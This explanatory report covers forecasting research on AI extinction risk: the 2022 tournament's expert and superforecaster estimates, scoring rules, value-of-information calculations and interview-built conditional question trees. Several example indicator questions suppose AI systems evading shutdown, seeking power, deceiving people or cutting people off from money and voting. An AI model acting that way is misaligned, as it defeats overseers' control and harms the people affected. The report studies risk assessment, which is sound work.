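# Using forecasters to find the questions that matter most for AI risk and to rate policies against it

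## What forecasters are asked about AI risk, and why the choice of question matters

Researchers who want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence might become often ask people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction before the end of the century. From 2022 on, some also began to ask which events of the next few years would change that probability most, and how much a proposed law or safety measure would lower it. Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group run by the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleague Josh Rosenberg.

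The usual method is a forecasting tournament, in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Earlier tournaments included questions such as who would win a foreign election. Two kinds of participant matter for AI risk. A domain expert, such as a researcher who publishes on AI, takes part because of their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. A superforecaster is a generalist with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts, such as someone who beat most other participants for a year or two on questions about elections and gold prices.

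A question needs resolution criteria, the rules that settle whether the answer was yes or no. The prediction "AI will soon write well" has no such rules. One tournament question was about the year by which an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers. Its criteria required the system to do most of the writing with minimal human input.

Organisers then score forecasters for accuracy. Let *f* be the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is 2(1 − *f*)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The logarithmic score is ln(*f*), which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast down to minus infinity. Someone who says 80% for rain on a day when it rains gets a Brier score of 0.08 and a logarithmic score of −0.22. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster can expect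 the best score by reporting what she believes.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ in how well they separate forecasts of rare events, and most forecasters consider AI extinction a rare event. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.960 and 1.996, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore recommends the logarithmic rule for extreme risks. It also rejects the proposal to penalize underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, because forecasters would then report higher probabilities than they believe, and it prefers to let policymakers decide how much each kind of error matters.

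A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 1%, but raise it to 4% if, by 2030, AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. This is usually written P(U|c), where U is the ultimate question, the distant outcome that the researchers care about, and c is an indicator question, a nearer and checkable one whose answer may change the estimate of U.

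### The 2022 tournament

FRI's first large exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Earlier estimates of such risks were scattered across sources such as a table in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a quick survey at a conference and a few think-tank reports. They couldn't be compared because their definitions of an AI disaster ranged from mild harm to extinction. In a long interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled that the XPT's organisers had spent about six months on definitions alone. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

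Every participant answered questions about extinction and catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' conclusions. At each stage they wrote down their reasons, and the organisers offered money for explanations that persuaded others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range forecasts, rewarding participants for how well they predicted one another's estimates.

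Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, gives these medians:

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI specialists among the experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. There were only 29 of these specialists, and they were not a random sample of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

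In the tournament, both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other non-human causes, for which the historical record supplies something like a base rate, at about 0.004%. Karger thinks this result counts against the idea that experts simply worry more about everything or handle tiny probabilities badly. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that people with high estimates for AI also tended to have high estimates for biological and nuclear risk, so a general disposition towards alarm or calm may also play a part.

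The two groups also had fairly similar expectations about technology. The experts forecast that an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, would arrive in 2046, and the superforecasters forecast 2060. For the three bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The groups disagreed more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Across the 45 shorter-range questions, the participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed more than the organisers expected. This suggests that those questions, though each looked sensible, did little to locate the disagreement about extinction.

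Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report "minimal convergence" after months of argument and millions of words, and ask why forecasters with money at stake moved so little. In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when embarrassing feedback is further off. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate fits this explanation well, but I would expect the pattern of forecasts from anyone who sincerely believes the danger starts late.

 

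Participants gave more mundane explanations for why more people didn't change their minds. In comments under FRI's announcement, several recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, slow comment threads, and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten their own reasoning. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The comments are only a few people's recollections, but a better format might have changed more minds. FRI followed up in 2023 with a smaller project on what drives the disagreement.

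### What a bare probability leaves out

A minister who reads these results learns that one group's estimate is 3% and another's is 0.38%, but not what she might see in the next five years that should push her towards one or the other, or whether a licensing scheme for AI developers would lower either number. Karger concedes in the interview that policymakers can hardly base a decision on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet, and that they find it easier to trust analysts who explain the mechanisms.

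The participants' own priorities were only loosely connected to their extinction probabilities. The organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the eightfold gap between their estimates. The superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when they had to divide $50 billion from scratch in the closing survey. Hadshar's explanation is that the choice also depends on factors such as whether anyone can reduce the risk and how much money already goes to it, which an extinction probability does not include.

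As for what would change the number, the main tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. A survey afterwards had a few. Participants estimated the risk by 2100 on the supposition that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.)

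These answers show more about why the groups disagree than the headline medians do. The groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about nine before they were asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, and by a factor of six afterward. Different expectations about whether AGI arrives by then therefore explain only a little of the disagreement, and most of it concerns what happens once such systems exist. But people who have to decide now can't use a question that resolves in 2070, so they need indicators that resolve within a few years and still bear on what happens by the end of the century.

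### Scoring questions, explanations and policies

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock described this problem in their programme paper, months before the tournament opened. They argue that existing tournaments are good at tracking short-range events that anyone can verify, but that these events may have little to do with extinction, and the questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. They propose to keep scoring short-range accuracy and also to measure the quality of the questions, explanations and policy options, which tournaments had left to the organisers' taste. Where there is no outcome to check against, skilled forecasters would predict one another's judgments.

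Karger and colleagues want teams to build conditional trees, diagrams in which each branch is a possible event and later probabilities depend on the branch taken. In their illustration, an AI system that passes a demanding programming test by 2030 raises the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 from 10% to 45%. A tree that starts with whether the Red Sox win the World Series teaches nothing, because the growth estimate is 15% either way. A good question also has to concern an event that might really happen, so the useful ones fall between two extremes. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 0.001%. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would change the estimate very little.

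Under their proposal, an explanation earns credit when it makes its readers more accurate. The organisers take each reader's squared error before reading and subtract the squared error after. If an explanation moves a reader from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and the writer gains 0.20. If the event does not happen, the writer loses 0.20. This removes the reward for rhetoric that persuades readers without making them more accurate. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for participants in the XPT, announced the same aim of persuading people in the right direction. But this kind of score does little to separate good explanations from bad ones when hardly anyone changes their forecast, as was the case in the XPT.

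For policies, teams would estimate how the probability of a disaster would change if a government immediately put a measure into force, with all else the same, and then compare measures by the reduction in risk per dollar. These estimates are the hardest part to check against facts, because nobody ever observes both the world in which the government acted and the world in which it did not. Agreement between two skilled teams may therefore reflect a shared misconception, as the paper acknowledges.

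They also roughly estimate how much these improvements might reduce risk. They start with a 10% risk of extinction from biological threats, which ordinary expert advice would cut to 8%. If better policy rating improves that two-point reduction by 20%, better explanations by 25%, better questions by 10% and better forecasts by 30%, the reduction grows to 4.3 points and the risk falls to 5.7%. They call these effect sizes guesswork, and the calculation is best read as showing how the parts should fit together. Poor questions would weaken everything that builds on them.

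### From questions to policies and back

FRI has since arranged these parts in a cycle, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Researchers first decide on the scope of a project and gather the main arguments on each side. They then look for the questions whose answers would most inform decision-makers, and collect forecasts on them to learn which dangerous events are likely and under what circumstances. Next they ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most, and at what cost. They take the results to policymakers and ask whether any of them were useful and what would make them more so. The replies shape the next round of questions. McCaslin and colleagues call this picture somewhat stylised, and many projects will cover only part of the cycle.

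Forecasting research, including the XPT, had mostly focused on finding accurate forecasters and combining their estimates. The XPT's organisers asked experts to comment on the draft questions, but in a fairly unstructured way, and they had no means of telling which questions were the most informative. Accuracy on the chosen questions has not settled the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well.

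The tournament had no ready method for the two remaining tasks, finding informative questions and rating policies. To find informative questions, researchers need a measure of how far an answer would move someone's probability for U. To rate policies, forecasters have to compare a world with the policy to the same world without it.

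## How to measure what an answer would change

The simplest way to compare indicator questions is by relative risk, which is the probability of the ultimate outcome if the indicator event happens, P(U|c), divided by the forecaster's current probability of that outcome, P(U). If the event would raise her forecast from 1% to 4%, its relative risk is 4. A relative risk of 1 means the event would not change her forecast, and a value below 1 means the event would lower it.

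Relative risk is a poor guide to which questions are worth asking, though, because it doesn't account for how likely the event is. A question about the nuclear attack on Tokyo would score very well by that measure. Relative risk also covers only one of the two possible answers. If a warning sign has not appeared by its deadline, the forecaster should become a little less worried.

When a person's forecasts are consistent with each other, the average change she expects from learning the answer to a question, with each possible change weighted by its probability, is always zero. If a forecaster's estimate is 10%, for example, it might have a one-third chance of rising to 20% and a two-thirds chance of falling to 5%. The possible rise adds 3.3 percentage points to the average and the possible fall subtracts 3.3. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she would have reason to raise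 it today. A useful measure therefore has to count a fall as a gain in knowledge, just like a rise.

### The formula

McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence of a new probability *p* from an old probability *q* is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

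Suppose a forecaster's earlier forecast was *q* and she now believes *p*. D is how many points worse she now expects *q* to score than *p* under the logarithmic score. It is zero if her forecast hasn't changed and positive if it has moved in either direction.

The value of information (VOI) of an indicator question is the average divergence over its two answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

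VOI is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For VOI to be high, the event must have a real chance of happening and must change forecasters' minds a lot if it does. The event doesn't have to cause the outcome, so a symptom of danger can score as well as a source of it.

The idea is much older than its use in forecasting. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to design experiments whose purpose is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

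The formula needs four probabilities, but the surveys asked for only three: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). The fourth follows, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible later ones:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c).

P(c) × P(U|c) is the probability that both events happen, so it cannot be larger than P(U). This is the coherence condition, and it limits the relative risk to at most 1/P(c), so only events that the forecaster thinks improbable can have a large relative risk. An event with a 39% chance can multiply the forecaster's estimate of P(U) by no more than about 2.6, while one with a 0.5% chance can multiply it by up to 200.

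Even skilled forecasters often broke this rule at first. The survey software checked each answer and prompted forecasters to revise any that broke it, and the researchers wrote to anyone whose final answers still did not fit. FRI has published its calculations as *voivod*, a package for the statistical language R, with one function for people who gave three probabilities and another for people who also gave P(U|not c). The package also computes the value of discrimination, a related measure for disagreements between two people.

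### The most that anyone could learn

A VOI of 0.002 nats means little by itself. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest VOI that any question could have for the same person. The best possible question would reveal U itself. She would then go to 100% with probability P(U), and to 0% otherwise. Putting those values into the formula gives

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)),

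which is the entropy of U, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is certain either way and reaches its peak, 0.69 nats, at 50%. VOI divided by this entropy is the share of maximum VOI.

A question's VOI cannot exceed the maximum, because it also equals the person's present entropy minus her average entropy after hearing the answer, and entropy is never negative. The share can therefore be described as the fraction of her uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average over both answers. A technical note by McCaslin and colleagues wrongly states the equality for a "yes" answer alone. Someone who moves from 0.1% to 10% on hearing "yes" becomes less certain, because 10% is closer to 50%, and her entropy rises from 0.008 to 0.325 nats. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves the correct version, that the expected information equals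 the expected reduction in uncertainty.

Researchers divide VOI by the most a person could learn because people start from very different probabilities. The experts in the same study put AI extinction at about 17% on average. Someone at 17% can learn at most 0.456 nats, while someone at 0.1% can learn at most 0.0079, nearly sixty times less. If researchers averaged raw VOI over a mixed group, the most worried members would largely determine which questions were chosen. The share gives a confident sceptic the same weight as anyone else, but it hides how little uncertainty she started with.

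### Two respondents

In the study that built questions from interviews with experts, one superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. The indicator event was AI systems preventing large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting, moving freely or using the internet by 2030. The superforecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if it happened, a relative risk of 100.

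The probability of both events together is 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%. That leaves 0.05% for extinction without the indicator event, so P(U|not c) is 0.05% divided by 0.995, still about 0.05%. The divergence for "yes" is 0.1 × ln(100) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999), or 0.367. The divergence for "no" is 0.00015. Weighted by 0.005 and 0.995, they add up to a VOI of 0.0020 nats. The entropy at 0.1% is 0.0079 nats, so the share of maximum VOI is 25%.

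For comparison, another forecaster might also start at 0.1% but give an indicator event a 39% chance and a relative risk of 1.9. These were the superforecasters' average answers to a question about whether an expert panel would judge, by 2030, that pathogens able to cause extinction were possible and would soon be practical to make. The forecaster's probability of extinction would rise to 0.19% after a "yes" and fall to 0.042% after a "no". The VOI is 0.00025 nats, about 3% of the maximum.

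| Respondent | P(U) now | P(c) | P(U) after yes | P(U) after no | VOI in nats | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.0020 | 25% |
| Invented respondent | 0.1% | 39% | 0.19% | 0.042% | 0.00025 | 3% |
| Real one, if P(c) were 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.095% | 0.00018 | 2% |
| Real one, if P(c) were 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0.0047 | 59% |
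| Real one, if P(U\|c) were 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.095% | 0.00007 | 1% |

The event with the 39% chance comes out so far behind because it is too common to be a strong warning sign of extinction. About three quarters of the invented respondent's extinction probability lies in futures where the pathogen event happens, compared with half of the real respondent's in futures where people lose access to money or voting. But the pathogen event happens in 39% of all the futures the invented respondent considers, and nearly all of those end without extinction, so a "yes" does little to identify the futures that end in extinction. The other event happens in only one future out of 200, and those futures contain half the extinction probability, so a "yes" would be a much stronger warning, though the answer will almost certainly be "no".

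The last three rows show how much the 25% depends on the respondent's estimate of the event's probability. If the respondent had said 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the share would have been 2%. At 1%, the most that the coherence condition allows, it would have been 59%. Few people can tell from experience whether something has a one in 200 or a one in 2,000 chance, and being scored on ordinary forecasting questions gives them little practice at it. McCaslin and colleagues looked at this respondent's answers and concluded that they were sincere and not the result of a misplaced decimal point, but a sincere guess about such a small probability can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

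This one person also largely determined the question's place in the ranking. The question's average share across all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, the highest of any question for 2030, but the average across the other seven was about 0.5%. The group's average relative risk is 13, but the other seven average about 1, and three of them would not have changed their estimates at all. An arithmetic mean of ratios is biased upwards even without such an outlier. If one person's estimate would rise a hundredfold and another's would fall a hundredfold, their average relative risk is 50.

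McCaslin and colleagues defend the plain average by arguing that one unusual answer among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. Eight people are too few to show whether it does. They also report two checks that are worth reading alongside any ranking by mean share. The first is how far each question lies above or below the same respondent's average, which stops people who give large numbers to everything from dominating. The second is how often a question beats the others in repeated resampling of the answers.

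The result also depends on whether one averages the answers or the shares. The invented respondent, who has the group's average P(c) and relative risk for the pathogen question, gets a share of 3%, but the superforecasters' shares for that question average 1.4%. McCaslin and colleagues compute each person's share separately and then take the mean, so readers cannot calculate the published shares from the published average probabilities.

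### When forecasts don't fit together

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes leaving incoherent forecasts as they are. In its example, someone starts with a 10% probability for U, then considers a related event and estimates how likely it is, and how likely U is if it does or doesn't happen. These estimates imply 13% for U. The post counts the difference as part of the event's value, reasoning that a question must be informative if considering it changed your mind.

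The reasoning fairly describes what the exercise did for that person, but it mixes the benefit of thinking about a question with the benefit of learning its answer. Suppose she would say 13% whichever way the event turned out. Learning the answer would then make no difference to her forecast, but the formula still gives 0.0046 nats, or 1.4% of her maximum. Most of the questions that the superforecasters rated in FRI's study averaged less than that. To choose which events to watch, it seems better to have people settle on a revised P(U) before computing the VOI. The post's code also labels its result as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, which makes the unit wrong but doesn't affect the share of the maximum.

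### What an answer is worth to someone who must act

In decision analysis, "value of information" has had a different meaning since the 1950s: the benefit of learning something before choosing instead of after, which this report calls decision value. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists several ways to quantify it. Robert Schlaifer used the expected gain in money, for someone indifferent to risk. He and Howard Raiffa later used the expected gain in utility, and their *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (reprinted in 2000) applies utility theory to practical problems such as how much to sample. Ronald Howard used the most that a person should pay for the answer. One of his examples was a construction company that could pay to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract, which was worth money only because the company could still change its own bid.

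Suppose a minister can adopt a policy that costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the risk without the policy is P, the policy saves $50 billion × P on average, so it pays for itself when P is above 2%.

She now believes the risk is 10%, and the answer to an indicator question would move her to 20% with probability one third or to 5% with probability two thirds. The question's VOI is 0.026 nats, about 8% of her maximum and higher than that of any question in the superforecasters' ranking. But its decision value is zero, because she should adopt the policy whether the risk is 5%, 10% or 20%.

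Now suppose she starts at 1.9%, and the question has a 40% chance of a "yes", which would move her to 2.5%, and a 60% chance of a "no", which would move her to 1.5%. Its VOI is 0.0006 nats, less than 1% of her maximum. Without the answer she rejects the policy, because it would save 0.95 and cost 1. After a "yes" it would save 1.25, a net gain of 0.25, so the answer is worth 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. If these amounts are in billions of dollars, she should pay up to $100 million for the answer to a question that a ranking by VOI would put near the bottom.

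Frankel and Kamenica give the general rule for a choice between two actions. If a person switches actions at a threshold *r*, news that moves her probability from *q* to *p* has value only if *r* lies between *q* and *p*. Its value is then proportional to the distance from *r* to *p*. With a threshold of 50%, news that moves her from 49% to 90% is very valuable, but news that moves her from 51% to 90% has no value, even though the two pieces of news are almost the same.

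Decision value can also account for what an answer costs and when it arrives. If the minister's policy has to start by 2035, an answer that comes in 2050 is no use to her. If a panel of experts would charge $200 million to settle the question, she should not commission it. VOI accounts for neither cost nor timing, and nats don't convert into dollars. The question "Will AI have caused human extinction by 2100?" gets a perfect VOI score of 100%, but its answer would come too late for anyone to use. The Effective Altruism Forum post excludes indicator questions that share resolution criteria with U, which removes the most obvious cases, but a question about whether AI will have killed half of humanity by 2095 would still score very well. Comparisons by VOI therefore make most sense among questions that resolve at about the same time.

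Both measures apply to one answer at a time. Two questions with shares of 5% each may have a combined share of only 5% if they are nearly the same question in different words, or much more if each answer helps to interpret the other.

### Why use VOI at all

To compute a decision value, somebody has to list the available actions, estimate what each would achieve, and put a figure on the harm. People dispute the figure for human extinction, for example because they disagree about whether the loss includes all the generations that would never be born. In the minister's second case, the answer was worth 0.1 because she put the loss from the disaster at 100. If she put it at 200, she would adopt the policy at any risk above 1%. All three of her possible estimates are above that, so the answer would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if she put the loss at 80 or less, because the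 policy would not be worth adopting even at a risk of 2.5%. The VOI is 0.0006 nats whichever loss she assumes. Forecasters can therefore rate the same list of questions by VOI even if they would never agree on how bad extinction would be or which laws a government might pass.

There is also a mathematical link between the two quantities. Imagine a large number of decision-makers with equal stakes but different thresholds for action. For each threshold *r* between the old probability *q* and the new probability *p*, the news is worth the distance from *r* to *p*. If one adds up these values and gives each threshold the weight 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)), the total is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

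D(*p*, *q*) = ∫ (*p* − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)) d*r*, taken from *q* to *p*.

VOI is thus the decision value an answer has for a group of people who would act at different levels of risk. The answer that moved the minister's estimate from 10% to 20% or 5% was useless to her because both are above her threshold of 2%, but it would help anyone whose threshold lay between 5% and 20%.

At low risks, the logarithmic measure's weights give thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% about the same total importance as those between 0.1% and 1%. A rival measure, the expected squared change in probability, treats all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally, so almost everyone in its crowd would ignore a risk below 1%. Frankel and Kamenica show that it too corresponds to a real decision problem, whereas the plain distance between two probabilities does not. Switching to squared change lowers the real superforecaster's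 share from 25% to 5% and the invented respondent's from 3% to 0.05%. The logarithmic version seems better for extinction, since many people would want a government to act on a risk well below 1%. But a published share depends heavily on the choice of formula, which most readers will never notice.

VOI is most useful when researchers have a long list of possible questions and do not yet know who will use the answers or for what. An official who already has a particular policy and a rough threshold in mind should calculate the decision value from the start. If she used a VOI ranking to shorten the list, the question worth $100 million would probably be among the first she cut.

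## Interviewing experts for informative questions: conditional trees

VOI can rank a list of questions, but someone has to write the list first. To get one, FRI ran a study between May 2022 and October 2023. Its researchers interviewed 24 people who work on AI risk about the events that would change their estimates, turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and had two small groups rate the most promising ones. McCaslin and colleagues published the method and results in August 2024.

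### An hour with an expert

FRI's conditional trees give each event's relative risk as a multiplier. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with the chance that someone is infected with a virus. Learning that the person has been vaccinated halves that chance, and learning that they have also been exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5. A starting chance of 4% would fall to 2% and then rise to 7%.

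A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a type of diagram that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular in the 1980s. In a full network, arrows can join any number of events, and the builder has to give a probability for each event under every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. If four yes-or-no events point to extinction, extinction alone requires 16 conditional probabilities. FRI's interviewers usually asked for only three events in a row and a new extinction estimate for each. Most interviewees understood the idea within ten minutes.

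The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War, is another structured way to collect expert judgment. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds, which usually brings their answers closer together. FRI's interviewees each talked to one researcher, once, and nobody asked them to agree. An event that only one expert had thought of therefore stayed on the list, whereas a Delphi panel might have dropped it to reach a consensus.

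Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, on the XPT's definition, and pressed for a single number. One person would only say more than 0.1% and less than 50%. After a few minutes on the main forces behind the risk, the interviewer asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise this probability the most. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely. The interviewee brainstormed for five or ten minutes, picked the best event or combined several, added detail, and gave a new extinction estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewee then did the same for 2050 and 2070, looking each time for a stronger sign of danger. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the highest-value questions.

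The interviewers changed some of this procedure along the way. The dates seemed too late to experts who expected very capable AI soon, so the interviewers let people suggest their own. Experts who started with a very high estimate sometimes named events that would lower it. Many people still tended towards dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% floor. McCaslin and colleagues regret that the interviewers never asked for the probability of each event, because a VOI can't be calculated from the interviews without it. On average, the events interviewees chose would have multiplied their extinction estimates by 1.9.

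FRI found its 21 experts through recommendations from its funders and contacts. It had hoped for a range of views, but 13 of the experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the team added three superforecasters from the XPT with estimates under 10%. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a test of the method doesn't need a representative sample. That seems right for testing whether interviews can produce informative questions at all, but a list of questions drawn mostly from worried people will mostly contain the signs they look for. Fifteen of the 21 experts named something about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

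### From a worry to a question

FRI had a team of eight write the resolution criteria rather than asking the interviewees to do it, since few of the experts had practice at this and the hour-long interviews left little time. One writer drafted several versions of each question, and colleagues looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" even though the expert's event had not happened, or "no" even though it had. They also moved thresholds and dropped conditions when the answer seemed almost certain in advance. The interviewer had the final say.

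One interviewee described a "warning shot", meaning a harmful incident that falls well short of extinction. In this one, AI takes away many people's control over their own lives in some administrative domain, for example by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is feeble. The writers turned this into the question about access to money and voting that supplied the worked example for VOI. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any one country do at least one of these things:

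- keep 1% of the population from a substantial part of their financial assets, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year
- keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- bar more than 5% of citizens by law from certain housing or jobs for a year

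To give forecasters a sense of scale, the writers noted that British banks had frozen nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 over suspected financial crime.

An outsider could resolve this question, as intended, but it no longer includes the feeble response. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the experts expected such an incident to raise the risk of extinction so much, when it might frighten governments and AI companies into acting. FRI replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful reaction. It added that the worried participants in another of its projects, many of whom had also taken part in this one, thought a series of deadlier incidents would lower the risk.

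The interviewee had already answered Aldred's objection by assuming that the response would fail. The people who rated the finished question had to guess at the response, and some may have guessed differently. The writers kept that condition in another question, about AI systems causing more than a million deaths by 2050, by requiring a panel of experts to judge that the world's response had barely reduced the chance of a repeat.

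### Screening with one-minute forecasts

Forecasting 75 questions carefully, at 20 minutes each, would take one person 25 hours, so eight superforecasters first went through them at about a minute each. All eight put the risk of extinction from AI below or close to 1%. The experts had less time, so five colleagues and collaborators who knew worried experts well ranked the questions as they thought the experts would.

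FRI chose 13 questions for the main survey. Eleven came from the interviews, and two were popular AI questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The interview questions included favourites of the superforecasters, favourites of the stand-ins, and some that looked likely to separate the two groups. To check the screening, FRI also drew two at random from those both groups had ranked in the bottom half. The eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. Eleven actual experts answered three or six each, so each question had only four to six expert ratings. Seven of the superforecasters later rated eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the screening had eliminated.

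For the questions that resolve by 2030, the screening was close to useless. The superforecasters' one-minute ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with their 20-minute ratings of the same questions. Every superforecaster in the quick round gave no value to a question about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, would double every two years. After 20 minutes, the same group ranked it second. The one respondent whose rating moved the question about access to money and voting to the top gave it 25% of maximum VOI, up from 1.8% in the quick round. The same person's rating of a question about extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, though the wording of that question had changed between rounds.

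The later questions had a higher overall correlation, at 0.99, but one person's extreme rating of the question about a million deaths may explain most of it. That rating hardly changed between the rounds, and a single value that large can produce a high correlation almost by itself. For the questions below the top two, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

The stand-ins did worse than chance on the 2030 questions. Their rankings correlated negatively and strongly with the real experts' ratings, and the experts' second favourite was one of the two questions FRI had drawn at random from the bottom half. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the 2030 questions they discarded might have appealed to these experts more than the average one they kept. The stand-ins did moderately well on the questions for 2050 to 2070.

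The question about a million deaths ranked first overall, even though it had failed the screening. A likely reason is that FRI ranked questions by the median of the quick ratings but by the mean of the final ones. One very high rating among eight hardly affects the median, but it can raise the mean enough to put a question first.

### Nine times as informative as what?

The table gives the average share of maximum VOI for the nine interview questions that the superforecasters rated highest, and for three others that help with the comparison. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 17%.

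| Indicator event | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI keeps many people from money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
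| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading developer's AI turns out to have deceived people | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI enters nuclear weapons control, or nuclear experts worry about it | 2030 | 0.68% | not asked |
| Spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
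| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment for superhuman AI (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
| AI matches humans in a two-hour examination (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Companies let AI do much of their purchasing | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

FRI compared the interview questions with ten AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, mostly the ones with the most users. The superforecasters rated nine of the 13 interview questions higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

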